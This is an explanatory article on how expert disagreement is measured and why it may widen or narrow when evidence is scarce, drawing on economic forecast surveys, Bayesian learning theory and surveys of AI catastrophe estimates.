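# Expert disagreement about risk when evidence is scarce

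## How disagreement among experts is measured

Expert disagreement, which economists also call dispersion, is the spread of different people's estimates of the same quantity at the same time. Every quarter the European Central Bank asks a panel of professional forecasters about growth, inflation and unemployment in the euro area. *Term Structure of Uncertainty* (Binder, McElroy and Sheng) reports that in the third quarter of 2009, during the financial crisis, their estimates of growth five years ahead typically lay only about a quarter of a percentage point from the panel's average. Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe vary much more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

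Scarce evidence is the obvious explanation for disagreement about AI risk, but the ECB's panel gives some reason to doubt it. Economists have decades of growth figures, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so each expert has to rely on prior beliefs, which differ. If that is right, estimates should spread apart wherever evidence is scarce, including for earthquakes and ice sheets. Yet in that same quarter of 2009, the ECB's forecasters disagreed about growth one year ahead roughly three times as much as about growth five years ahead (a typical distance from the average of 0.8 percentage points, against a quarter of a point), though growth five years ahead is surely harder to predict.

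Suppose an engineer has to judge how likely a dam is to fail within ten years. Her prior is what she believes before she considers a given body of evidence. A signal is a piece of that evidence, such as an inspection report; it is public if every engineer has read it and private if only she has. The base rate is how often dams have failed in the past, and it depends on the reference class, the set of past dams she chooses to count. The forecast horizon, the time between the forecast and the outcome, is ten years. Evidence is scarce when the observations are few, noisy or only indirectly relevant to this dam.

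### Measures of spread

The usual measure is the standard deviation. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) calculates it by squaring each forecast's distance from the average forecast, adding up the squares, dividing by one less than the number of forecasters and taking the square root. Squaring gives forecasts far from the average a great deal of weight. If five experts put the chance of a disaster at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points. If the fifth expert alone changes her estimate to 50%, it rises to 21 points.

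The high-low range is even more fragile, since it depends on only two people (here it goes from 4 points to 49). It also grows with the size of the panel. For estimates drawn from the same bell curve, the range averages about 3 standard deviations in a panel of ten and about 5 in a panel of a hundred, so a bigger survey will look more divided because of its size alone. The contrast between Yampolskiy and LeCun is a high-low range, and both are probably famous in part because their estimates are at the extremes.

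The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the estimates, is 2 points in the example both before and after the fifth expert changes their mind. Some researchers prefer it for this robustness. Others use what Clements and colleagues call the quasi-standard deviation, half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles, which equals the ordinary standard deviation when the estimates follow a bell curve. However, the interquartile range can miss a minority altogether. If 80 out of 100 experts answer 1% and the other 20 answer 90%, it is zero, but it rises to 89 points if ten more experts switch from 1% to 90%.

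Small panels make this worse, because each quartile depends on only a few answers. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has averaged around 40 members since 1990, and the ECB's survey a little under 60. Subgroups in surveys about AI can be far smaller. Fewer than one in ten of Field's 111 respondents were AI safety researchers, so any figure for that group describes at most 11 people.

Experts also round their answers. If they all answer in multiples of five, the interquartile range can only be 0, 5, 10 and so on, so a real shift of opinion may not change it. The high-low range can be off by up to one rounding step. Rounding has little effect on the standard deviation unless the true spread is no bigger than that step.

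### Points, ratios and log odds

When experts fall into two camps, their disagreement can be measured as the difference between the camps' medians or as the ratio, and the two methods can give opposite answers about whether disagreement has grown. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that worried about AI had a median estimate of 20% and a sceptical group had one of 0.12%. If the medians rose to 40% and 1.2%, the difference would grow from about 20 to 39 percentage points, but the ratio would fall from about 167 to 33.

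| Measure of the gap | 20% and 0.12% | 40% and 1.2% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 19.9 | 38.8 | nearly doubles |
| Ratio of medians | 167 | 33 | falls by four fifths |
| Log odds | 5.3 | 4.0 | falls by a quarter |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 10% has −2.2, 1% has −4.6 and 0.1% has −6.9, so each tenfold change in a small probability changes the log odds by about the same amount. The scale is symmetrical around 50%, so 99% has log odds of +4.6.

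Whether the two groups moved apart or closer together depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or log odds. Points are the better scale for deciding how much to spend on preventing the catastrophe, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Log odds are better for studying how evidence changes people's views. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence that two people interpret in the same way adds the same amount to the log odds of both. Evidence that multiplied everybody's odds by ten would take the worried group from 20% to 71% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%. The gap would grow from 20 to 70 points even though everyone agreed about the evidence. In the table, the sceptics' odds rise tenfold and the worried group's only 2.7 times, so the sceptics moved further and the two groups are now closer in log odds.

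Log odds and ratios exaggerate small differences at the ends of the scale. Rounding 0.12% to 0.1% barely changes its gap in points from an estimate of 20%, but it raises the ratio between them from 167 to 200. Rounding to a whole percentage gives zero, which leaves both the ratio and the log odds undefined. Log odds also exaggerate differences at the top. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Field at 99%. The difference is less than one point and quite possibly reflects only how somebody wrote the number down, yet in log odds it is as large as the difference between 50% and 9%.

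### Disagreement and individual uncertainty

None of these measures shows individual uncertainty, which is how unsure one person is and appears in the width of that person's probability distribution. To observe it, a survey has to ask for more than a single number. The US and ECB surveys ask each forecaster to divide 100% probability among intervals (inflation between 1 and 1.5%, between 1.5 and 2%, and so on), which yields a histogram for each person.

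Take two economists who both expect inflation of 2%, each with a standard deviation of 3 points, so that neither would be much surprised by 5% or by −1%. Both are very unsure, and they agree completely. Now take two others, one expecting −1% and the other 5%, each with a standard deviation of only 0.3. If one averages the two distributions in each pair into a single pooled distribution, the pools are almost equally wide, with variances of 9 and 9.09. In the first pair the width is all uncertainty, and in the second it is nearly all disagreement. The general rule is:

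variance of the pooled distribution = average individual variance + variance of the individual means

In symbols, for N experts with means μᵢ and variances σᵢ², the right-hand side is (1/N) Σσᵢ² + (1/N) Σ(μᵢ − μ̄)², where μ̄ is the average of the means. (The divisor here is N, where the standard deviation above used N less one.)

The rule also covers events that either happen or do not, such as a catastrophe. If an expert gives the event a probability p, the variance for that expert is p(1−p). When two experts both answer 50%, the pooled variance is 0.25, and all of it comes from individual uncertainty. When one answers 0% and the other 100%, the pooled estimate and variance are the same, but all of the variance comes from disagreement. A published average of 50% could come from either pair.

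In the ECB's survey, most of the width of the pooled forecast distribution comes from individual forecasters' uncertainty rather than disagreement among them. Vansteenberghe (2024), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, finds that average individual variance makes up 73% of the total variance for inflation a year ahead, in data that run to the second quarter of 2026. He adds that all respondents must answer on the same grid of intervals, because misaligned intervals widen the pooled distribution and the extra width is then mistaken for disagreement.

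Because many surveys collect only single-number forecasts, economists have long used disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty. Most of the evidence is against this practice. In the review by Clements and colleagues, the American results are mixed. One study finds a modest positive link, another finds hardly any, and a third finds a strong one, which later critics dispute because of the way the study fitted curves to very coarse histograms. *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty*, by Rich, Song and Tracy, reports a very weak relationship in the ECB's panel, and *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, by Rich and Tracy (2018), calls it economically insignificant, however volatile the period. Rich and Tracy also wrote the review with Clements, so these sources are not quite independent, but the review cites other people's work on the Bank of England's and the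 ECB's surveys that reaches similar conclusions.

Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, suggest why disagreement tracks uncertainty only some of the time. They show that uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variability that forecasters expect in future shocks common to them all. A looming oil crisis, for example, can make every forecaster less certain without making them disagree more. When times are calm and the horizon is short, this second term is small and disagreement is a fair guide to uncertainty, but over long horizons it may not be. In the ECB's data, Binder and colleagues find that average uncertainty nearly always rises with the forecast horizon, whereas disagreement may rise, fall or do neither. Both rose in the Great Recession, but disagreement later fell while uncertainty stayed high.

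Disagreement and uncertainty can move in opposite directions. Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues (2023), in *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty*, find that American consumers disagree less in recessions and that their disagreement is negatively correlated with the usual measures of uncertainty. However, their index records only whether people think business conditions are better or worse, not by how much. In the model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), forecasts converge as the information behind them becomes outdated, while each forecaster becomes less sure. If anything like this happens in practice, close agreement among experts is poor evidence that they know much.

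### Holding the question constant

Two spreads are comparable only if the same sort of people answered the same question. The forecast horizon is the easiest thing to get wrong. Forecasts of growth for a calendar year converge as the year runs out, because more of the year's data are available. Dovern and Fritsche (2008), in *Estimating Fundamental Cross-Section Dispersion from Fixed-Event Forecasts*, compared the spread of current-year forecasts in the US survey with the spread of forecasts for the next twelve months. For growth, the correlation was only 0.58. One of their remedies is to average each person's forecasts for two calendar years, with weights that shift as the year goes on. In the second quarter, for example, the current year gets 75% of the weight and the next year 25%. Their best methods bring the correlation as high as 0.94 for some variables.

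The answer format also affects the measurements. In 2014 the US survey halved the width of its inflation intervals, from one percentage point to half a point. Vansteenberghe shows that this change explains a break in the data that could be mistaken for an effect of the Federal Reserve's 2012 announcement of a numerical inflation objective.

Two forecasters with identical beliefs could give different answers because they interpret the question differently, even when it looks precise. Official statistics are revised, and the questionnaires do not specify which release to forecast. In an extreme case that Clements and colleagues take from earlier work, the published growth rate of American residential investment in the third quarter of 1976 began at under 3%, rose over successive revisions to nearly 16% and ended near −5%. The surveys also do not specify whether a single-number forecast should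 be the mean, the median or the most likely value.

Measured disagreement about AI risk depends on how experts interpret the question and on which experts are surveyed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that "doom" may refer to human extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly, and someone who thinks extinction unlikely may think disempowerment quite likely. In Field's survey, respondents rated their agreement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated on a five-point scale, with 1 being strong disagreement. Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and industry respondents 3.6. Including more safety researchers would have changed the spread of answers even if nobody's views had changed.

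Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare two surveys that differ in many ways. They asked people attending a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer before the talk fell in the 40–60% band, whereas AI researchers had given a median of 5% to almost the same question in 2023. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend, and their version of the question asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They also chose from seven bands, while the researchers wrote in a number, so the audience's survey would have recorded both 0.12% and 4% as "under 5%". More than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, and about an hour of talk and discussion raised the audience's mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and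 Soares list most of these differences. The two surveys don't show how much of the 45-point gap would remain if both groups had answered the same question on the same day.

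## What theory predicts when evidence is scarce

If the same experts answer the same question again and only the amount of evidence has changed, they may move closer together or further apart, depending on why they first disagreed. The standard rule for updating a belief is enough to work out the main possibilities.

Two engineers are estimating how fast a dam is sinking, in millimetres a year. Each has a prior in the shape of a bell curve, with mean m. The prior's precision (one divided by its variance) determines how much weight it deserves against new evidence. If the prior has a precision of 1, and so does each of n independent measurements that average x, an engineer's new estimate is:

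(m + nx) / (1 + n)

An expert's prior counts for as much as one measurement with a precision of 1. After n such measurements, the variance of her probability distribution falls to 1/(1 + n), so she grows more confident with each one, whatever it shows. Poor evidence has the same effect as little evidence, because nine measurements with a precision of 1/9 count for only as much as one with a precision of 1.

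### Three sources of disagreement

If the engineers have different priors and see the same measurements, the gap between their estimates shrinks. If one starts at 2 mm and the other at 6 mm, their estimates are 3.5 and 5.5 mm after one measurement of 5 mm, and 4.7 and 5.1 mm after nine measurements averaging 5 mm. The measurements add the same amount to both estimates and so cancel out of the difference. After n measurements, the gap is the original gap divided by 1 + n.

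Now give a whole panel of engineers the same prior but separate instruments, and let none of them see the others' results. With no measurements they agree completely, because they all report the prior. With n measurements, each engineer's average is off by a random error with a variance of 1/n, and she gives that average a weight of n/(1 + n). The variance of their opinions is the square of the weight times the variance of the errors:

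(n/(1 + n))² × 1/n = n/(1 + n)²

Disagreement among the engineers rises from zero to a peak at n = 1, where private evidence is exactly as precise as the prior, and then falls. One measurement pulls each engineer away from the shared prior but isn't enough to bring them all close to the truth.

Finally, two engineers might share the prior (4 mm) and the measurements but interpret the measurements differently. One thinks the instrument reads 2 mm too high and the other 2 mm too low, so if the readings average 5 mm, one takes the evidence to indicate 3 mm and the other 7 mm. Their estimates are the same before any measurements, 3.5 and 5.5 mm after one, and 3.1 and 6.7 mm after nine. After n measurements, the gap is n/(1 + n) times the 4 mm between their interpretations.

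| Measurements (n) | Different priors: gap | Private evidence: variance of opinions | Different interpretations: gap | Each expert's own variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 3.6 | 0.1 |

So scarce evidence widens disagreement if experts have different priors, or if their private evidence already outweighs the prior, because they would then disagree more if they had less of it. Otherwise scarcity keeps experts together. We can't tell which is happening from the experts' own uncertainty, because it falls as evidence accumulates in every case. After nine measurements, the engineers who disagree about the instrument are 3.6 mm apart, but each has a standard deviation of only 0.3 mm and so is quite sure that the other is wrong. The first measurement makes the biggest difference in every column, which is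 why a single rare event can halve a disagreement or start one.

The steady decline in the different-priors column also requires the engineers to be equally confident at the start. If both start with an estimate of 4 mm, but one has a prior precision of 1 and the other 9, three measurements averaging 10 mm move the less confident engineer to 8.5 mm and the more confident one to 5.5 mm. The evidence has created a disagreement even though neither engineer made a mistake. The gap shrinks from then on if the average stays at 10 mm. Bullock, who writes about political partisans, argues that people who follow Bayes' rule need not come to agree as they learn. He concludes that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias.

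### When the sources combine

Real experts probably differ in all of these ways at once. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (Kuhle, 2013) allows for two of them, in a model where speculators with different priors and private signals decide whether to attack a currency. With the precisions used above, Kuhle's formula for the variance of their opinions becomes (v + n)/(1 + n)², where v is the variance of their prior means.

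Private evidence can make disagreement grow at first only among people whose starting points are close compared with how unsure each of them is. The variance of those starting points, v, must be below one half, which is half the variance of each person's own prior. Above that level, disagreement falls from the first measurement onwards. For the engineers who start at 2 and 6 mm, v is 4, and the variance falls from 4 to 1.25, 0.44 and 0.13 as n goes from 0 to 1, 3 and 9.

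Differences of interpretation add one more term. If they have a variance of w and are unrelated to the priors and the private errors, then:

variance of opinions = (v + n + wn²) / (1 + n)²

The spread of expert estimates equals v, the spread of the experts' priors, when there is no evidence, and approaches w, the spread in how they interpret evidence, as the evidence becomes unlimited. Experts with almost no evidence will therefore disagree more than experts with unlimited evidence only if v is larger than w. A single survey can't show which is larger, because many combinations of v and w produce the same level of disagreement. Finding out requires measuring how the spread changes with the amount of evidence.

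Scarce evidence may also affect w, because experts have more room to disagree about what evidence means when it bears less directly on the question. Two engineers might disagree more after reading many records from other dams than they would with no records.

### Different priors and the merging of opinions

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under one condition, two people with different priors who watch the same endless stream of data will eventually make the same predictions about its future. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives the proof and the condition, which is called absolute continuity. For both people to expect agreement, neither may give zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Their priors can otherwise differ by any amount. But if one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another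 is certain that it lands heads 70% of the time, they will still disagree however many tosses they see.

The proof uses the ratio between the probabilities that the two people gave to the data so far. Under absolute continuity, this ratio settles at a positive number. Once it has settled, new data no longer favour one person's predictions over the other's, so their predictions must have become the same.

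The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who starts by giving heads a probability of 11% and an optimist who starts at 89%, with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. (Strictly, agreement about a coin with one fixed bias follows from a related theorem.) After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. However, the theorem concerns the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event, which has fallen only from 99 points to 23. They still disagree noticeably about whether the long-run share of heads will be above or below roughly 64%. By QuantEcon's approximation, the largest difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 14,000 tosses.

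That doesn't much help people estimating the chance of something that has never happened, since they have no long run of outcomes to wait for. Absolute continuity is also a strong assumption. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that a workable theory of learning needs real restrictions on what people believe, preferably drawn from experiments on human behaviour.

### Private evidence and agreeing to disagree

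Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves that two people with the same prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge, even if they base them on different information. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out believing that every bias is equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. The one who gets heads puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

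The proof starts from the set of situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge between the two people. If the first person would answer 2/3 in every one of those situations, whatever he had privately seen, then the probability across the whole set is 2/3. If the second person would answer 1/3 in every one, that probability is 1/3. But with a shared prior there is only one probability across the set, so the two answers must be equal.

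The two people can know each other's answers and still disagree. Aumann gives a case where one person says 1/2, the other says 1/3 and both know it, yet neither has any reason to change their answer, because the second person is unsure whether the first knows the 1/3. Agreement may also take several rounds. If each person had tossed the coin four times, and one got three heads while the other got only one, they would again announce 2/3 and 1/3. But if neither knew how many times the other had tossed the coin, each might give more weight to their own number. They would then have to keep revising and announcing their numbers until they matched.

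Private evidence can therefore explain why experts disagree before they hear each other's estimates, but it is a poor explanation for why they still disagree afterwards. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people should assign different probabilities only if they have different information. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". He did not think this conclusive, because people can respect each other's judgement and still suspect each other of systematic errors.

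He also considered methods of reconciling experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing the group's. He concluded that these methods make sense if the experts are in effect exchanging information, but not if their priors simply differ. So if discussion closes a gap between experts, private evidence is a plausible cause of the gap, although the experts may just have given in to social pressure. If the gap remains after they discuss their evidence at length, different priors or interpretations become more likely.

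When people cannot announce what they believe, others have to infer it from their actions. Amador and Weill (2006), in *Learning from Private and Public Observation of Other's Actions*, model a large population in which everyone sees two noisy signals of the population's average action, one public (such as a price) and one private (such as local gossip). In the model, learning is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, say this implies that disagreement starts low, rises to a peak and then falls towards zero, much as it does in the private-evidence column of the table.

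Their own data do not fit that pattern, because forecasts of US growth and inflation differ most at the longest horizons, where private information is least useful. The ECB's forecasters in 2009 seem to fit the rising side of the hump better, since they disagreed less about growth five years ahead than about growth one year ahead. They had almost no useful evidence about so distant a year, so they may all have fallen back on similar long-run averages. A panel will do this only if its members share a prior, and experts on an unprecedented event may not share one.

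### Shared evidence that people interpret differently

Company announcements are useful for studying differences of interpretation because everyone gets the same figures. In *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, Kandel and Pearson (1995) examined trading volumes and share prices around such announcements and argued that the pattern is inconsistent with the assumption that traders interpret public information identically. They then tested the assumption on brokerage analysts' earnings forecasts, and the revisions seemed inconsistent with it too.

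Some forecast revisions are hard to explain unless analysts interpret the same news differently. Suppose that after an announcement the analyst with the higher forecast raises it and the one with the lower forecast cuts it. The first analyst must have taken the news to point to something above her own forecast, and so above her colleague's as well. If he had interpreted it as she did, he would also have raised his forecast, however strongly he held his prior.

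Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that more data may not settle what the evidence means, even when people have almost no doubt about how to interpret it. Their argument is easiest to follow with two possible states of the world (the dam is failing or it is sound) and a public series of inspections, each ending in an alarm or an all-clear.

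In the standard model, everyone knows how reliable the inspections are, for example that 70% end in an alarm if the dam is failing and 30% if it is sound. The long-run share of alarms then reveals whether the dam is failing, and the engineers' priors stop mattering. In a modified model, each engineer allows a tiny probability that the alarms have nothing to do with the dam. Their expectations also differ very slightly, with one thinking a failing dam produces alarms 70% of the time and the other 71%, each give or take a quarter of a percentage point.

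Suppose the share of alarms settles at 70%. The first engineer concludes that the dam is failing. The second finds the figure outside his range, and after so many inspections he cannot attribute that to chance. He can only conclude that the alarms are meaningless, so he returns to his prior. If their priors for a failing dam were 1/3 and 2/3, their probabilities will remain at least about 1/3 apart, whatever share of alarms they observe. Yet each was nearly certain at the start that he would learn the truth and the other would not.

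An endless series of inspections amounts to a single observation here, namely the long-run share of alarms. An engineer's final odds that the dam is failing are:

prior odds × (density of that share if the dam is failing / density of that share if it is sound)

The density is how strongly the engineer expected that share. More inspections give a more exact figure for the share, but they don't correct the density.

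This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. The two engineers come to agree perfectly about how many alarms to expect next year, as the theorem requires, but they still disagree about the dam. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that people rarely care about the future frequency of signals. Economists who evaluate a policy, for example, want to know what it will do, and they wouldn't learn that by predicting one another's published estimates.

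The general result is stronger than the example of two engineers whose ranges just miss each other, which may seem contrived. For every version of the standard model, Acemoglu and colleagues construct some vanishingly small doubt that produces large and lasting disagreement. Not every small doubt has this effect. In their main example, the outcome depends on how fast a person's probabilities fall as the share of signals moves away from the expected figure. Lasting disagreement is possible if they fall slowly, like a power of the distance, but it vanishes along with the doubt if they fall as fast as the tails of a normal distribution. The outcome therefore depends on how people treat results they regard as very unlikely, which few experts ever have to spell out.

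This doubt is often reasonable, because past some point more of the same evidence supports a conclusion less. In one of the paper's examples, inspectors are looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be close to proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest faulty measurements or unusual local geology.

When the doubt is small enough, Acemoglu and colleagues also find a long middle period in which the two people's beliefs are very close. Both interpret the coarse early evidence in much the same way, but their beliefs later depend on fine detail that they interpret differently. Disagreement can therefore begin wide when evidence is scarce, become narrow for a long time and then widen again, so a panel whose views are converging may not end up agreeing.

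### Copying the consensus and seeking confirmation

The theory so far assumes that experts report their own beliefs and take evidence as it comes. In practice, they may copy a public consensus, which makes disagreement look smaller than it is, or favour evidence that confirms what they already think, which increases disagreement.

People can have good reason to copy each other's verdicts. Suppose they judge one after another whether a dam is safe. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier verdicts but not the earlier clues. If the first two say "safe", a third person whose clue points to "unsafe" has two clues against one, so she should also say "safe". Everyone after her should do the same, whatever their own clue, so their verdicts add no information. There is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two clues were both wrong, and then everyone may agree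 on a mistake. Economists call this an informational cascade. *Social learning with private and common values* (2006) describes it as the familiar result when everybody has the same stake in the answer. If people also have private preferences that affect their choices, those choices eventually reveal the truth, although beliefs may concentrate on the wrong answer for a long time first.

With numerical forecasts, experts usually copy others only partly. If each expert's published figure gives 80% of the weight to the consensus and 20% to their own estimate, a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in their own estimates will shrink to 1 point in the published figures. Experts have most reason to lean on the consensus when their own evidence is weak, so scarce evidence could produce a narrow, uninformative spread. Answers collected before anyone sees the group's are a better measure of what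 each expert would have said alone.

A public consensus can also reduce what the group learns. In their model, Amador and Weill (2012) find that when people can learn from each other privately, releasing more public information at the start lowers the amount they eventually know. Patton and Timmermann explain that people rely less on their private information, so less of it reaches others. In the 2006 version of the model, Amador and Weill propose rewarding people for departing from the average. A forecaster faces roughly the opposite incentive if being wrong alone hurts her reputation more than being wrong along with others.

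Confirmation-seeking, by contrast, can push experts further apart. Aumann reports that the psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him in conversation that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit their earlier views. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of a disaster at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. They then see eight pieces of evidence, four of which should double the odds and four of which should halve them. Together, the eight pieces should leave both estimates unchanged. But if each expert ignores half of the evidence against their own view, the worried expert's odds quadruple, which raises that estimate to 50%, and the sceptic's odds fall to a quarter of what they were, which lowers that estimate to about 0.25%.

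Like a difference of interpretation, protecting an opinion can only drive experts apart when they have evidence to interpret, and the more mixed evidence they see, the more they disagree. Outsiders also have trouble distinguishing the two. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an economist who believes that peers have little influence on people, and who therefore doubts the data or methods of any study that finds a large effect. She may be protecting her opinion, or she may be right that a surprising result is more likely to be faulty.

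Even quick feedback doesn't always expose experts who filter the evidence, though it should, because filtering will make their predictions worse. *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* reports on analysts whose forecast of a company's quarterly earnings was far from the consensus and wrong. When they revised their full-year forecasts, they moved less in the direction of the surprise than analysts who had been close to the consensus. These analysts find out within months whether they were right. When an event may happen only once or never, experts can collect arguments for decades without a result that shows which of them were filtering.

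## US growth and inflation forecasts at long and short horizons

Economic forecasters get the regular feedback that experts on rare events lack. They forecast growth and inflation and find out within about two years how far off they were. If accumulating evidence brings experts with different priors closer to agreement, it should do so among economic forecasters.

Patton and Timmermann studied the forecasts that Consensus Economics, a London survey firm, collects every month from private-sector economists. The US panel had 15 to 33 members at a time, with an average of 26. Each month, its members forecast consumer price inflation and the growth of real GDP (the economy's total output, adjusted for inflation) for the current calendar year and the next one. Each year from 1991 to 2008 therefore has 24 rounds of forecasts, from January of the previous year to December of the year itself.

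Tracking forecasts for a single year as it approaches isolates the effect of evidence fairly well. If economists disagree less about 2001 in June 2001 than they did in June 2000, the obvious explanation is that they know more about 2001. A drop in disagreement between 1985 and 2005, by contrast, might only reflect a calmer economy.

### How far disagreement falls

On average over the 18 years, the standard deviation of growth forecasts falls from 0.42 percentage points at a 24-month horizon to 0.07 at a one-month horizon. For inflation, it falls from 0.44 to 0.08.

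| Months to the end of the year | Growth: actual spread | Growth: arithmetic alone | Inflation: actual spread | Inflation: arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | – | 0.44 | – |
| 18 | 0.37 | – | 0.41 | – |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Most of the fall comes in the last 12 months, and much of it is mechanical, because less of the year is left to forecast. By the end of June, half of the year's price rises have already happened. If forecasters know what happened in those six months and disagree about the remaining six exactly as much as they did in January, their forecasts for the whole year will be only half as far apart. The "arithmetic alone" columns show this effect, calculated by treating the annual figure as the sum of twelve monthly changes (as Patton and Timmermann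 do in their model) and scaling down the spread at 12 months.

The actual spread falls no faster than the arithmetic alone would cause, and in the last three months it falls more slowly. One likely reason is that official figures come out late and are then revised, so forecasters are never quite sure about the months that have already passed. The steep decline within the year is poor evidence that economists come to agree about where the economy is going.

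The forecasts from 24 to 12 months ahead are more informative, because none of the target year has happened yet. Over those 12 months, the spread of inflation forecasts narrows by about a quarter, while the spread of growth forecasts hardly changes. Lahiri and Sheng (2009), in *Learning and heterogeneity in GDP and inflation forecasts*, suggest a reason. Using forecasts for the G7 countries, including the United States, from 1990 to 2007, they found that growth forecasts contain little information more than six quarters ahead, whereas inflation forecasts have some predictive value beyond 24 months. Growth forecasters therefore have almost no useful information for the first six months, and they disagree by about 0.4 points throughout that time.

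Experts who shared a prior and differed only in their private evidence would nearly agree at long horizons, where evidence is scarce. The average growth forecast two years ahead barely changes from year to year, as one would expect if forecasters were reporting a long-run average, but they don't all report the same average.

### A model with personal long-run means

In Patton and Timmermann's model, each forecaster has a figure of her own for average growth in the long run, μᵢ, and mixes it with a forecast based on current data:

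forecast = ω × μᵢ + (1 − ω) × data-based forecast

The weight on her own long-run mean depends on how badly the data predict at that horizon:

ω = E / (κ² + E)

Here E is the average squared error of the data-based forecast, and κ² is a constant that determines how readily forecasters move away from their long-run means. A smaller κ² gives more weight to the long-run mean, just as a smaller prior variance gives more weight to the prior in the example of the engineers and the dam. For growth, κ² is estimated at about 0.3. If the data-based forecast has an average squared error of 0.9, the forecaster gives her own long-run mean 75% of the weight. If the error falls to 0.1, that weight falls to 25%. In the version for inflation, the weight on the long-run mean is about 5% three months before the end of the year and under 1% in the last month.

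The data-based forecasts can differ too. Each forecaster observes the current month's growth with some noise, part of it common to everyone and part of it private. The private part disappears after a month, because by then everyone has seen the others' published forecasts. All the forecasters process these readings in the same statistically optimal way.

Private noise has little effect on long-range forecasts of growth because growth returns to its average fairly quickly. In the model, an estimated 89% of a temporary boom survives from one month to the next, so only 6% remains after 24 months. Disagreement about the state of the economy today therefore gives two economists almost no reason to disagree about growth two years from now. The argument is weaker for inflation, where the monthly estimate is 98.1%, which leaves 63% after 24 months, though the estimate is imprecise enough to allow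 a much lower figure.

Patton and Timmermann chose the model's parameters to match the spread of forecasts, and the errors of the average forecast, at six horizons from one to 24 months. They then tested whether the model needs each source of disagreement. Without private noise, it fits the growth forecasts almost exactly as well. When every forecaster has the same long-run mean, it fits badly at all but the shortest horizons. The test statistic for differing means is 12.98 for growth, far above the 5% significance threshold of 2.71, and 2.97 for inflation, just above it.

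The tests are less informative about private evidence than they seem. For growth, the estimated standard deviation of the private noise is zero, but its standard error is 2.3, far larger than any of the other standard deviations in the model, so the data can hardly measure private noise. The model can fit the data without private noise, but this doesn't show that forecasters have none.

The growth model passes an overall test of fit, but the inflation model fails it, mainly because economists disagree more in the last few months than the model predicts. One month before the end of the year, their inflation forecasts are spread by about 0.07 points, almost as much as the average forecast's typical error of 0.08. Patton and Timmermann call this a puzzle, because neither old priors nor private evidence should matter much by then. Growth forecasts are also spread by 0.07 points at one month,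 but this is small compared with the average forecast's typical error of 0.30. That error is large partly because the forecasts are compared with revised figures.

### Optimists who stay optimistic

If forecasters each assume their own long-run mean, the same people should be optimistic year after year. To check, Patton and Timmermann ranked the forecasters each year and divided them into thirds. If the rankings were due to luck, a forecaster would have a one-in-three chance of being in the same third a year later. For growth forecasts more than a year ahead, forecasters in the most optimistic third had a 66% chance of staying there, and those in the most pessimistic third had a 58% chance. Only 7% of the optimists were among the pessimists a year later. For long-range inflation forecasts, those in the highest third stayed there 70% of the time.

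Positions were less stable for forecasts of a year or less, where growth pessimists were pessimistic again only 45% of the time. The model implies this too, because short-horizon forecasts depend more on the data and less on the long-run means.

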